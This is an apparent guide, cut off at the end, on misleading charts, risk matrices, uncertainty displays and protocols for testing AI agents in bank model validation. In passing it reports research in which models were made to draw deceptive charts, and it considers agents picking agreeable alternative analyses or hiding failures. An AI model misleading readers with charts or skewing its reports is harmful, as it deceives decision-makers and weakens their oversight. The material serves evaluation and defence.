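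All three experiments used small groups of online workers and charts with almost no context. Someone who has followed the loan book for years can also judge from experience whether 0.3 percentage points is a lot, so the effect on them could be weaker.

### When a cut axis is justified

Correll and colleagues reject the rule that every axis should start at zero. They reproduce a chart tweeted by *National Review*, in which a temperature axis starting at 0 degrees makes global warming look like a nearly flat line. Zero has no special meaning on the chart's Fahrenheit scale. Share prices are another exception, because small movements can mean large gains or losses. In quality control, it is more useful to compare measurements with an expected value, so the chart should show distance from that value.

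Chad Skelton, who writes about charts, says most line charts should start at zero, unless zero is arbitrary or a full axis would hide a small but important change.

Zero is a meaningful baseline for a default rate, but a small change can still matter. Suppose the lender's board has set a limit of 3.2%. A line chart from 2.5% to 3.5%, with the limit drawn in, clearly shows that the rate has crossed it. Bars should still start at zero, since readers compare their lengths.

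Charting software often fits the axis of a line chart to the data, so a quarter in which a rate moves by 0.02 points can look as dramatic as one in which it moves by 0.5. Someone should therefore choose the axis range before seeing the results, based on how large a change would alter a decision. An agent that redraws the chart each quarter should keep that range, or state on the chart that the range has changed.

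### Averages that hide what happened in each segment

A chart that shows only the total can also mislead. It can hide the fact that both segments of the loan book got riskier over a year if the lender made fewer segment B loans and more segment A loans over the same period.

| Illustrative figures | Segment A | Segment B | Whole loan book |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD last year | 2.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| PD this year | 2.1% | 7.4% | 2.63% |
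| Share of loans last year | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of loans this year | 90% | 10% | 100% |

A line chart shows the average PD falling, although the PD rose in both segments, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If the segments' shares had stayed the same as last year, the average PD would have risen to 3.16%. The higher PDs therefore added 0.16 percentage points, and the shift towards segment A subtracted 0.53.

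The chart is accurate. With 10,000 loans in both years, expected loss falls from $2.70 million to $2.37 million. But it would be a mistake to conclude that borrowers have become safer. If the lender relaxes its standards for that reason and segment B returns to 20% of loans, expected loss will be $2.84 million, more than it was at the start.

The faulty join from earlier, which lowered the average PD to 2.6%, produces nearly the same chart. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether the lender changed its business or the agent lost the data. Showing the number of loans in each segment lets the reader tell, because the total stays at 10,000 if the business changed and falls to 9,000 if the agent lost the data.

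An agent asked for "the default rate over time" will probably draw one line, because that is the literal request. The lender could require every such chart to include a line for each segment and a small table of loan counts.

### Colour thresholds and colour scales

Dashboards often show numbers as green, amber or red. Suppose the lender's dashboard is green for an average PD below 3%, amber from 3% to 4%, and red above 4%. The colour changes if the average PD rises from 2.99% to 3.01%, which adds $18,000 to expected loss, but stays amber if it rises from 3.01% to 3.99%, which adds $882,000.

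Thresholds can also make the aggregation problem worse. In the example above, the average PD falls from 3.0% to 2.63%, so the light turns from amber to green even though both segments got riskier that year. A light for each segment would help, and so would printing the number and its change beside the colour.

Maps and heat maps use darker shades for higher values, but the shades may cover unequal ranges. If a map of default rates has shades for 0–1%, 1–2%, 2–3%, 3–4% and 4–20%, regions at 2.9% and 3.1% look different while regions at 5% and 19% look the same.

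When software sets the colour range automatically, it typically gives the darkest shade to the highest value in the data. If the worst region has a default rate of 4% in March and 8% in June, it is equally dark on both maps, so an agent that redraws the map each month would hide the doubling. Dividing regions into five equal-sized groups has a similar drawback, because a fifth of them are always in the darkest group, even in a very good year.

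Rainbow colour scales have a bright band around yellow that can make an ordinary difference look like a boundary. Colour-blind readers may not be able to tell red from green.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines the chance of an event with the loss it would cause. Each row covers a range of probabilities and each column a range of losses, and the cells are usually coloured from green to red. Organisations often use one for risks such as fraud and outages, for which they have little data. *Risk matrices*, an article from the University of Ballarat in Australia, lists uses including ranking risks, justifying proposals and showing that a control has worked.

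Suppose a bank sorts risks into five probability bands, each 0.2 wide, and five loss bands, each $20 million wide. It numbers each set of bands from 1 to 5 and multiplies a risk's two band numbers to get its score.

| Illustrative event | Chance | Loss | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System outage | 0.39 | $39 million | 2 and 2 | 4 | $15.2 million |
| Payment fraud | 0.41 | $21 million | 3 and 2 | 6 | $8.6 million |

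The matrix ranks the fraud first, although the outage's expected loss is 77% larger. The outage is just below the upper limits of both its bands, while the fraud is just above the lower limits of its bands.

The same bands can make a good control look useless. If new backup servers cut the chance of an outage from 0.39 to 0.21, expected loss falls by $7.0 million, but the outage stays in the same cell. If a new fraud check cuts the chance of fraud from 0.41 to 0.39, expected loss falls by only $420,000, but the score drops from 6 to 4. A manager who has to show progress on the matrix would choose the fraud check.

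### Cox's criticism

Tony Cox made the best-known case against matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of his objections is that a matrix gives the same rating to very different risks. In the example above, the cell that contains the outage covers expected losses from $4 million to $16 million. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

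He also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, this can happen when more likely events cause smaller losses, which is a common pattern. A bank, for example, may have frequent clerical errors that cost little and rare outages that cost a lot.

Suppose a risk matrix has two bands for each scale, with probability divided at 0.5 and losses at $50 million. An event is high risk if it is above both limits, medium if it is above only one, and low if it is above neither.

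| Illustrative event | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.60 | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
| Failed software update | 0.40 | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| Data centre fire | 0.15 | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

The event with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. In this example, the probability falls by 0.01 for every extra $1 million of loss. Among events that follow this pattern, every event rated low has a larger expected loss than every event rated medium. A bank that used the matrix to decide which of two such events, one rated low and one rated medium, was the larger risk would always be wrong, while tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

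Cox then proposed a minimum standard for risk matrices, which he called weak consistency. Every risk in the top category (red) should have a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom category (green). A red cell therefore can't share a side with a green one, because neighbouring cells have overlapping ranges of expected loss. The column for the smallest losses can't contain a red cell either, because its losses can be close to zero. A matrix that meets the standard still doesn't guarantee that an amber risk has a larger expected loss than a green one, and it doesn't rank the risks within a colour.

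The people who fill in the matrix add more errors. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If that held independently for both scales, 56% of risks would fall into four of the 25 cells. The same post cites research in which people understood phrases such as "likely" very differently, even when they had guidelines on what the phrases meant.

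An agent could make these problems harder to notice. It can read a hundred incident reports and fill in a matrix in minutes, but if the reports contain no probabilities, it has to turn words such as "occasional" into probability bands. The finished matrix looks the same whether the bands came from reported probabilities or from the agent's interpretation of such words. A bank should therefore require the agent to record the estimated probability and loss behind each cell, with their sources.

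### In defence of matrices

Matrices remain popular for some good reasons. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises them but acknowledges that they seem simple and intuitive, and that people especially favour them when data are scarce. For example, a team that has never had a data centre fire would get little use from a formula for expected loss.

The strongest case for a matrix is that it helps people discuss risks. If the head of technology puts an outage in the bottom row and the head of operations puts it in the middle, they learn that they disagree and can each explain why. This helps even if the bands are inaccurate. Commsrisk's *Are You Still Using Risk Matrices?* quotes two risk specialists, John Bugalla and James Kallman, who consider matrices useful for responding to known threats as part of audit and compliance, but useless for growing a business.

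Expected loss isn't always the right measure. A bank with $50 million of capital should worry more about a 10% chance of losing $60 million than about a certain loss of $6 million, although the expected losses are equal. Cox's criticism of risk matrices still applies, because they don't reliably rank risks by their threat to solvency either. The sensible compromise is to use a matrix to start a discussion and the underlying estimates to decide how to spend money.

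### Charts drawn and checked by AI

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can read or detect misleading charts, and it is much less clear how often agents draw them by accident. *ChartAttack* (2026) had models draw misleading charts on purpose by changing the design but not the data. The charts significantly reduced people's accuracy in answering questions about them. Models can therefore mislead people with charts, but a bank can't infer from this how often they do so in ordinary use.

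Accidental flaws are quite likely, because even experienced organisations make them. Rall and colleagues found a Human Rights Watch chart with two vertical scales, one unlabelled, and an Amnesty International chart whose trend line rose steadily despite missing data. An agent that relies on its software's default settings could easily truncate the axis of a line chart or change a colour range from month to month.

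The evidence suggests that a second model may not be a reliable check on the charts. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2025), ten models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about misleading charts, while only two did that badly on sound charts. The two sets had different questions, so the charts' flaws may not explain the whole gap. Newer models have also replaced those in the test.

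For *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025), Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues collected 2,604 real charts and labelled them using 12 types of flaw. They concluded that detecting misleading charts and naming their flaws was still very difficult for AI. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) also describes models as weak at recognising misleading charts, but cites studies in which detailed instructions improved their accuracy.

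These instructions may make models look better than they would be in practice. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) points out that the prompts in earlier tests often hinted that a chart might be misleading. An agent that copies a figure from a borrower's annual report into a credit memo gets no such hint. A bank that uses a model as a checker should therefore tell it which flaws to look for, though no list will be complete. *MisVisFix* (2025) cites an analysis that identified 74 types of problem in more than 1,000 misleading charts.

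Some of these problems aren't visible in the chart. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) distinguishes broken design rules, such as a cut axis, from faulty reasoning, such as showing only the data that support a claim. A chart of only the lender's three best quarters can follow every design rule, and a model given only the picture can't detect that the other quarters were worse.

A bank can test its own chart checker with the method in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which pairs each misleading chart with a faithful one that differs in only one way. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) also uses pairs, to test agents that work on web pages. The faithful charts reveal false alarms, where a faithful chart is flagged as misleading.

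Ordinary software can catch some flaws more reliably, because an agent usually draws a chart by writing code. The code contains the data and the axis's starting value, so a program can calculate the lie factor without interpreting a picture. According to Correll and colleagues, the chart design tool Draco has a fixed rule against bar charts that don't start at zero. A similar rule could stop a bank's agent from publishing the chart whose axis starts at 2.9%.

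### What to compare between a chart and its data

A reviewer needs both the chart and the data table behind it. The table below lists the main comparisons, with examples from the loan book.

| Part of the chart | What to compare with the data | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plotted values | The first, last, highest and lowest points | The chart shows 2.63%, but the table has 3.16% |
| Vertical axis | Where it starts, which way it runs and whether it changed since the last report | Bars start at 2.9% |
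| Time axis | The period shown, and whether equal gaps represent equal times | The chart leaves out the two worst quarters |
| Two vertical axes | How the lines look on one scale, or as percentage changes | Defaults and unemployment seem to move together only because of the scales |
| Circles and other areas | Whether area, not width, matches the value | A segment four times as large has 16 times the area |
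| Totals and averages | The same figures for each segment, with the number of loans | The average PD falls while both segments get riskier |
| Colours | The thresholds, and whether the range is the same as last time | The same dark red means 4% in March and 8% in June |
| Risk matrix | The estimated chance and loss behind each cell | The matrix ranks an $8.6 million risk above a $15.2 million one |
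| Title and labels | The definition, the unit and the size of the claimed change | "Defaults surge" above a rise of 0.3 percentage points |

Most of these comparisons take a minute or two with the table at hand. If time is short, the reviewer should probably start with the axis and the segment figures. The reviewer should also read the title last, after writing down what the chart seems to show, for the same reason that it helps to form an expectation before seeing an agent's answer.

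## How charts hide or distort uncertainty

A chart with an undistorted axis and sensible colours can still make a result look more certain than it is. The dashboard for the hypothetical loan book shows a single figure, an expected loss of $2.7 million, based on an average PD of 3%. But suppose other reasonable choices of data and method would put the average PD anywhere between 2% and 4.5%. Each percentage point adds $900,000, so the expected loss could range from $1.8 million to $4.05 million. A finance department that sees only the $2.7 million figure has no reason to plan for the top of that range.

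Adding a range to the dashboard helps only if readers know what the range describes.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

One source of uncertainty is that the lender has limited records. Say it has 25 years of them, with an average default rate of 3% and a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single year from the average) of one percentage point. The standard error measures how precisely the lender knows the average:

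Standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of years) = 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, which gives 2.6% to 3.4%.

Even if the lender knew the average exactly, next year could still be unusually good or bad. A 95% prediction interval, which covers individual years, extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the average, from 1.0% to 5.0%. More records would narrow the confidence interval but not the prediction interval.

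The model may also be wrong. The past 25 years may be a poor guide to the next year, or the agent may have used the wrong definition of default. The range from 2% to 4.5% reflects this uncertainty about the model.

| What the illustrative range describes | Default rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The average year | 2.6–3.4% | $2.35–3.05 million |
| A single year | 1.0–5.0% | $0.94–4.46 million |
| Reasonable choices of data and method | 2.0–4.5% | $1.80–4.05 million |

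The first two rows assume that annual default rates are independent and follow a bell curve. Real default rates have more extreme bad years than a bell curve predicts, so the upper end of the second range is probably too low.

In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) describe frameworks that call the three kinds of uncertainty in the table epistemic, aleatoric and ontological, in that order. They note that people often can't calculate doubt about a model and have to rely on expert judgement. Running many analyses can measure part of that doubt. For example, the 164 finance teams' choices added a spread that the standard error missed.

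The range that matters depends on the decision. The range for the average year is the right one for comparing the long-run cost of two lending policies, but a board that wants to know whether the bank could survive next year needs the range for a single year. Both decisions also require knowing how far the model could be wrong.

### Why readers mistake one interval for another

Charts usually draw different kinds of ranges, such as standard errors and standard deviations, as the same error bar, a thin line with a cap at each end. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of articles from the 2012 issues of the journal *Nature Methods*. Of the error bars in those articles, 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% were not explained.

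A board member who takes the range for the average year as a forecast for next year will think a loss above $3.05 million is very unlikely, but on the figures above, it happens in about 35% of years. To get the range for a single year, the reader would have to multiply the width of the average's range by the square root of the number of years, and few people will do that during a meeting.

In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues conclude from three randomised experiments that even experts confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes.

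Readers also misjudge intervals that overlap. Suppose two regions have default rates of 3.0% and 3.6%, each with a standard error of 0.2 points. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap between 3.2% and 3.4%, which many people take to mean that the difference could easily be due to chance. But the standard error of the difference is 0.28 points, so the p-value is about 3% and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

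### Intervals for averages and for outcomes

Hofman and colleagues tested the first confusion with a game. Participants would slide a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, and whoever slid it further would win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much (a standard deviation of 15.3 metres) that the special boulder raised the chance of winning only from 50% to 57%. It was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who maximised expected winnings.

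The first experiment had 1,743 participants, not counting those who failed an attention check. People who saw confidence intervals for the averages offered 80 Ice Dollars and put their chance of winning at 86%. People who saw prediction intervals for individual slides offered 50 and put their chance at 67%. The actual chance was close to 50%. Both groups overestimated the benefit, and the group that saw confidence intervals overestimated it more.

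Different axes could explain part of this gap. The axis ran from 99 to 105 metres on the chart with confidence intervals and from 70 to 130 on the other, so the same four-metre difference looked much larger on the first. A second experiment, with 1,830 participants left after the same check, therefore added a chart that showed confidence intervals on the wider axis. It also added an animation of individual slides.

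| What participants saw | Average offer for the special boulder |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on the wider axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animated individual slides | 49 |

The wider axis removed about half of the excess over prediction intervals, and the rest apparently came from the confidence intervals themselves. When participants drew the results they expected from 100 slides, those who had seen confidence intervals on either axis drew distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3 metres. The standard deviation was about 17.5 metres in the other two groups.

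Showing confidence intervals also made it harder to tell a small benefit from a large one. Hofman and colleagues repeated the test with a special boulder that won 76% of the time instead of 57%. The average estimate rose by 3 percentage points among people who saw confidence intervals, but by 10 among those who saw prediction intervals or the animation.

The participants were members of the public deciding about a single throw. A bank that lends to 10,000 people has more reason to care about averages, and replacing every confidence interval with a prediction interval would hide how precisely the bank has estimated them. It is safer to choose the interval that suits the decision and label what it covers.

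The percentage that an interval covers also affects readers' decisions. Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more cautious decisions after seeing a 95% interval than after seeing a 50% interval of the same forecast. One likely reason is that readers check whether the interval crosses a limit. If the lender's board has set a limit of $3.6 million for next year's loss, a 50% interval looks safe because it ends at about $3.3 million. A 95% interval of the same forecast extends to $4.46 million and looks alarming, although the chance of exceeding the limit is 16% in both cases.

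### Bars that seem to contain the data

Bars that show averages cause a different error, which George Newman and Brian Scholl described in 2012 and called the within-the-bar bias. People tend to rate a value inside the bar as more likely to belong to the underlying data than one equally far from the average but outside the bar, although nothing in the chart supports this.

In a risk report, the bias makes bad years seem rarer than they are. If a bar shows an average default rate of 3%, a reader will tend to consider a year at 2% more likely than a year at 4%. Error bars don't solve the problem, because Hofman and colleagues describe the bias as occurring when designers place error bars on top of bars. They left bars out of their own experiments for this reason. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2018), in *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*, call the bias robust and warn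 that it can lead to systematic errors in decisions.

When a bar shows an average, some readers treat its top as the highest value in the data. Kerns and Wilmer asked hundreds of people to draw dots on a bar graph where they thought the underlying data would be. About one in five made this mistake with graphs of averages, according to Medical Xpress (2022). They may be reading the bar as if it showed a count, because a bar that shows a count does contain everything it counts.

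Labels may not be enough to prevent this. *The Paradox of Certainty* reports that, among the charts it tested, people estimated averages least accurately from bars, even with clear labels and instructions. A single dot at the average worked better, but it can suggest too much certainty because it shows no variation. For the loan book, an agent could plot the 25 yearly default rates as small dots and mark the average among them.

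### The hurricane cone

Forecasts often appear as a line with a band that widens over time. The best-studied example is the "cone of uncertainty" on US National Hurricane Center maps. Forecasters set its width from their errors over the previous five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside the cone about two thirds of the time and, as PreventionWeb points out, leave it about a third of the time.

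In 2016, Ian Ruginski and colleagues tested how people read the cone. About 200 participants each saw one of five versions of a forecast and estimated how much damage the storm would do at a marked location. The versions were a cone with a central line, a cone without the line, a cone shaded to show probability, the central line alone, and a set of many possible tracks.

People who saw a cone expected more damage at the centre of the storm later in the forecast than earlier, while people who saw the separate tracks expected less damage later than earlier. Cone viewers were also significantly more likely to report that the display showed the hurricane growing. The cone widens only because forecasters know less about where the storm will be later on, and it doesn't show the storm's size.

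Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr followed this up in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* by asking directly about size and strength. In their first experiment, 179 students saw either a cone or a set of tracks on a map with an oil rig marked, and chose how large or intense the storm would be if it reached the rig. The cone again led people to expect a larger storm, according to Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia*. But people who saw the tracks tended to think the storm was weaker where the tracks were further apart, and they paid too much attention to any single track that passed through the rig.

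A chart of the loan book's losses over the next five years could mislead in both ways. If the chart shows a widening band, a committee may conclude that losses will grow, when the lender is only less sure about year five than about year one. If the agent draws 20 possible paths instead and one of them crosses the $3.6 million limit, the committee may worry about that path rather than count how many of the 20 cross the limit. A sentence under the chart, such as "the band widens because later years are harder to predict", would be easy to add, though none of these experiments tested whether it would work.

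### Quantile dotplots

A quantile dotplot turns a range of possible outcomes into a small number of dots that people can count. Each dot stands for an equal share of the outcomes. For next year's loss on the loan book, software would make one as follows:

1. It simulates 1,000 possible losses, using the average default rate of 3% and the standard deviation of one point.
2. It sorts the losses from smallest to largest and divides them into 20 groups of 50.
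3. It draws one dot for each group, at the group's middle loss, and stacks dots that are close together.
4. It marks the board's limit of $3.6 million.

Each dot represents 5% of the outcomes. The three highest of the 20 dots, at about $3.7 million, $4.0 million and $4.5 million, are beyond the limit, so the chance of exceeding it is about 15%. The exact figure is 16%. A reader can make this estimate by counting dots, without knowing what a standard deviation is.

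A 20-dot plot is too coarse for very rare events. The top dot marks the middle of the worst 5% of outcomes, so a loss with a 1% chance lies beyond every dot. A bank that plans for the worst year in a hundred needs many more dots or a separate figure for that loss.

Hofman and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which quantile dotplots and curves of cumulative probability both improved people's decisions about public transport. According to *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025), such designs help people reason about probabilities as frequencies, but fewer designs are available when a chart has to show more than one uncertain quantity. For example, a map of default rates in 50 regions has no room for a dotplot in each region.

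### Animated sample outcomes

Animation can also show frequencies. In a hypothetical outcome plot, software picks one possible outcome at random, shows it briefly, then replaces it with another. Hofman and colleagues' version showed 2.5 outcomes a second. At that speed, a committee that watched an animation of the loan book for ten seconds would see 25 possible years, about four of them above the limit.

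The number a committee counts varies by chance and could easily be two or six. Animation is therefore a poor way to read off one exact probability, but it is more useful for comparisons. If each frame shows a possible loss for each of two portfolios in the same year, viewers can see how often the first loses more than the second, even when a recession would hit both.

Hofman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people estimated how often one quantity would exceed another. People who watched such animations were more accurate than people who saw error bars or violin plots, in which a wider shape means a more likely value. Animated hurricane tracks also seem to give people a more gradual sense of risk than a cone, whose edge can look like the border between danger and safety. But in the boulder game, the animation did no better than ordinary prediction intervals, which also work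 on paper. A bank that circulates printed reports may therefore lose little by using prediction intervals.

A prominent average can weaken any of these displays. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested intervals, animated outcomes, smooth curves and quantile dotplots, each with and without a marked average. Adding the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. People may compare the two averages and ignore the uncertainty around them. A dashboard that prints "$2.7 million" in large type above a dotplot encourages readers to ignore the uncertainty in the same way.

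Reading a display correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites this as a reason to test displays with rewarded choices as well as questions about probability. A committee can correctly read a 16% chance of exceeding the limit and still not agree on whether 16% is acceptable.

### Labels for doubt about the model

None of these charts shows whether the model is wrong. A dotplot made from data missing 1,000 loans looks as tidy as a correct one. One remedy is to add a label with an expert's rating of how far to trust the forecast. Fygenson and colleagues tested such labels in three experiments with 923 people in total.

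Participants acted as operators of an electrical grid who had to switch off a circuit if wind was likely to exceed 50 miles an hour and start a fire. They saw a wind forecast with a 50% interval and earned or lost small amounts of money depending on their choices. The best strategy based on the forecast alone was to leave the power on when the chance of wind above 50 miles an hour was 25% or less and to switch it off when the chance was 50% or more.

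In the first experiment, with 296 people, some charts included a line of text saying that the forecasters' confidence was low or high. The low-confidence label made people more likely to switch off at 25%, but less likely at 50% and 75%. In each case, it moved them away from the choice the forecast supported. The high-confidence label had no effect in most cases.

These decisions are hard to call mistakes, because nobody has worked out how much a vague label should change a rational choice. But participants acted on the labels even though the labels apparently carried no useful information, since the outcomes that determined participants' pay followed the percentages in the forecast. A bank can expect the same if it prints "low confidence" beside an expected loss. The label would be more useful with a reason, such as "the records include only one severe recession".

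The second experiment, with 314 people, compared text with icons that used blur, transparency or traffic-light colours. The icons had broadly the same effect as the text, but people associated the traffic-light colours with danger much more strongly than they did the other designs. On a risk dashboard, where green usually means a small risk, a green light showing high confidence beside a large loss could easily look like good news.

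### Confidence scores and calibration

AI tools can attach a confidence score, such as "95% confident", to each answer. The score is supposed to be the chance that the answer is right. It is easy to confuse with a 95% confidence interval, which describes the data.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be correct. To check this, the lender could have people verify 200 reports and group them by the agent's score.

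| Stated confidence (illustrative) | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 83.5% on average | 200 | 165 | 82.5% |

The averages hide poor calibration at individual confidence levels. The average stated confidence is 83.5%, close to the 82.5% of reports that are correct. But reports marked 95% contain 15 errors instead of the expected 5, and a busy reviewer is most likely to skip those reports. Reports marked 60% are correct more often than their score suggests.

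The lender needs scores that are well calibrated and that also separate good reports from bad ones. An agent that marked all 200 reports "82.5%" would be perfectly calibrated, but its score wouldn't help anybody choose which reports to check.

High confidence scores take a lot of data to verify. If an agent marks 100 reports "99%" but is right only 98% of the time, its error rate is twice what the score implies, yet there is a 13% chance that all 100 reports are correct. Scores checked on routine monthly reports may also be unreliable for a new type of loan. A dashboard that displays a score should therefore show the agent's past accuracy at that score and the number of reports used to calculate it.

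The PDs need the same test. Segment B's 7% is calibrated if about 140 of its 2,000 borrowers default in an average year. An agent can be justifiably confident that it ran the approved model correctly even when the model's PD is too low.

### Feature-importance plots

A feature-importance plot ranks a model's inputs by how much its predictions depend on them. These plots often have titles like "What drives default?", which can lead readers to treat the inputs as causes.

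In the earlier example, the lender sent payment reminders only to segment B borrowers, and the reminders had no effect on defaults. If an agent's model includes reminders but not the segment, reminders will probably rank high as a predictor of default, because they identify borrowers from the riskier group. A manager who then stops the reminders to reduce defaults will still have 300 defaults a year.

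The plot accurately shows which inputs the model relies on, but it doesn't show what affects borrowers' behavior. Its ranking can also change when the agent adds another input. For example, once the model includes the segment, reminders should lose most of their importance, even though the reminders themselves haven't changed. A better title would be "Inputs the model relies on most". Any claim about causes needs separate evidence, such as a trial in which the lender sends reminders to a random half of a segment.

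These plots also give a reviewer little help in finding errors, because a model trained on the wrong loans produces an equally neat ranking.

### Summaries beside a chart

Many tools write a paragraph next to each chart. An agent might write "Expected loss remains stable at $2.7 million, reflecting the portfolio's resilience" beside a chart whose interval runs from $0.94 million to $4.46 million. The sentence omits this uncertainty and is easier to remember than the interval.

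Text can also partly correct the impression a chart gives. In the first boulder experiment, some participants got a caption that explained both kinds of interval, whichever chart they saw. With this caption, the gap between the two chart groups' offers shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to about 18. The gap in their estimated chances of winning fell more, from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on a caption to correct a chart that shows the wrong interval.

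A useful summary gives the range and states what the range covers and assumes. For the loan book, a summary could read, "Next year's loss will probably be between $0.9 million and $4.5 million, with about a one-in-six chance of exceeding the board's limit. This assumes that next year resembles the past 25." An automatic check can require the range to appear whenever the text mentions the expected loss.

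### Showing the analyses an agent didn't choose

An agent's display can also include results from other reasonable analysis choices. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people. Participants estimated the answer to a data-analysis question, saw results from an AI agent, and then estimated again. Some saw a single analysis with a deliberately extreme result, while others saw several analyses based on different defensible choices.

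The researchers measured reliance with a standard formula:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A reader who expects a default probability of 3%, sees an agent's figure of 4.5% and settles on 4.2% has moved 1.2 percentage points across a gap of 1.5, which gives the agent's figure a weight of 80%. A reader who ignores the agent gives its figure a weight of zero.

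Participants gave less weight to the extreme result when they saw the alternatives, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of all the results. They rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves. Seeing more analyses took more mental effort, but some of that effort went into understanding the problem. Nine analyses helped little more than three, and participants reported slightly more of this useful effort with three.

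For the loan book, the dashboard could show three results side by side: $2.70 million using all 25 years, $3.15 million using the last five years, when the average PD was higher at 3.5%, and $4.05 million using only recession years, when it was 4.5%. A committee could then discuss which period resembles the year ahead, which it had no prompt to do when it saw only a single figure.

The experiment was small, and the extreme starting result probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in everyday reports, where many results are near the middle. Experts had also approved the choices in advance, whereas an agent that picks its own alternatives could choose three that happen to agree, or let a manager pick the one with the lowest loss. All three results would also share any error made before the analyses diverge, such as a join that dropped 1,000 loans.

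## Measuring whether an agent adds anything to the review

A bank can find more errors after it brings in an agent even if the agent finds none of the extra ones. Suppose the hypothetical lender plants 10 faults in copies of its loan-book analysis, and its staff find 4 by hand. The lender then digitises its records, adds fixed tests such as row counts, and brings in an agent. The new process finds 8 faults, twice as many as before. If the digitised records and fixed tests would have found 7 without the agent, the agent added only one.

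Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a protocol to prevent this mistake in model validation, where independent staff test a bank's models. The US guidance on model risk doesn't cover such agents, so banks have to choose their own way of judging them.

### Three arms

| Arm | What it includes | Illustrative faults found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The bank's current practice | 4 |
| P1 | Digitised records and fixed tests, with no language model | 7 |
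| P2 | P1 plus one agent task | 8 |

P1 is a complete workflow that keeps a version of every record, runs every required test and leaves approval to people. P2 adds an agent without replacing any of this, so the bank can switch the agent off and continue with P1.

The difference between P0 and P1 is the gain from better records and tests, and the difference between P1 and P2 is the agent's contribution. For the second comparison, the bank has to keep the records, tests, tools and review instructions the same and add only one agent task at a time. It also scores the agent's output before anyone edits it, because a validator's corrections would make the agent look better than it is. The time spent on corrections counts against the agent.

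P1 is a useful comparison even for a bank with no fixed tests, because without it the bank can't tell which of the agent's findings a fixed test could produce with less effort. Building P1 might take such a bank a year, and an agent could perhaps find most of the same faults next month. That would be a real benefit, but probably a temporary one, since a fixed test such as a row count takes almost no computing time and gives the same answer every time.

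### How the scoring works

The test cases contain deliberately planted faults and harmless decoys. The fixed tests run first, and the agent's score depends on what those tests have already reported.

| What the agent does | How the protocol scores it |
|---|---|
| Repeats a fault that P1 already reports | No detection credit, though any hours saved count |
| Finds a fault that P1 doesn't report | Detection credit |
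| Reports a decoy as a fault | False alarm |
| Asks for a test or escalation that nobody needs | Unnecessary action |
| Adopts a false statement by the model's developer | Endorsed error, even if the agent questions it elsewhere |
| Returns nothing, or an unusable file | Misses every fault in that case |
| Finds a fault that a new fixed test could catch | Detection credit now, then a discovery credit when the test joins P1 |

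An agent can still be useful on faults that P1 has reported. It might work out why 1,000 loans disappeared, estimate how much that matters and draft the finding. The protocol measures this help only in hours saved, so that faster writing isn't counted as better detection.

The rule on missing outputs can greatly change a result. Suppose P1 misses two faults, and the agent finds one but returns an unreadable file for the case with the other. The agent's miss rate on these two faults is 50% under the protocol, which counts the unreadable file as a miss, but zero if the bank counts only readable files. Dropping failed runs would therefore make an agent that crashes on difficult cases look better than it is.

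The last rule makes the comparison harder for the agent over time. If the agent notices that a segment's defaults are far above the forecast, a simple calculation can catch the same problem next time. The bank adds that calculation to P1 between rounds, and the agent gets no more detection credit for catching that problem. The discovery credit records that the agent's finding led to the new calculation.

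### The scorecard case

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried out the scoring on six versions of the synthetic credit scorecard with the 550-point cut-off.

| Version | What is wrong | Does P1 report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Q718 | Wrong weight for applicants who use most of their available credit | Yes |
| Q204 | Applicants at exactly 80% of their limit fall into the wrong group, and the test plan omits that value | Yes, both faults |
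| Q593 | The developer claims the forecasts are accurate, but one segment had 45 defaults against 20 expected | No |
| Q861 | A study of one input lacks evidence on how it affects different groups | No |
| Q437 | Nothing | – |
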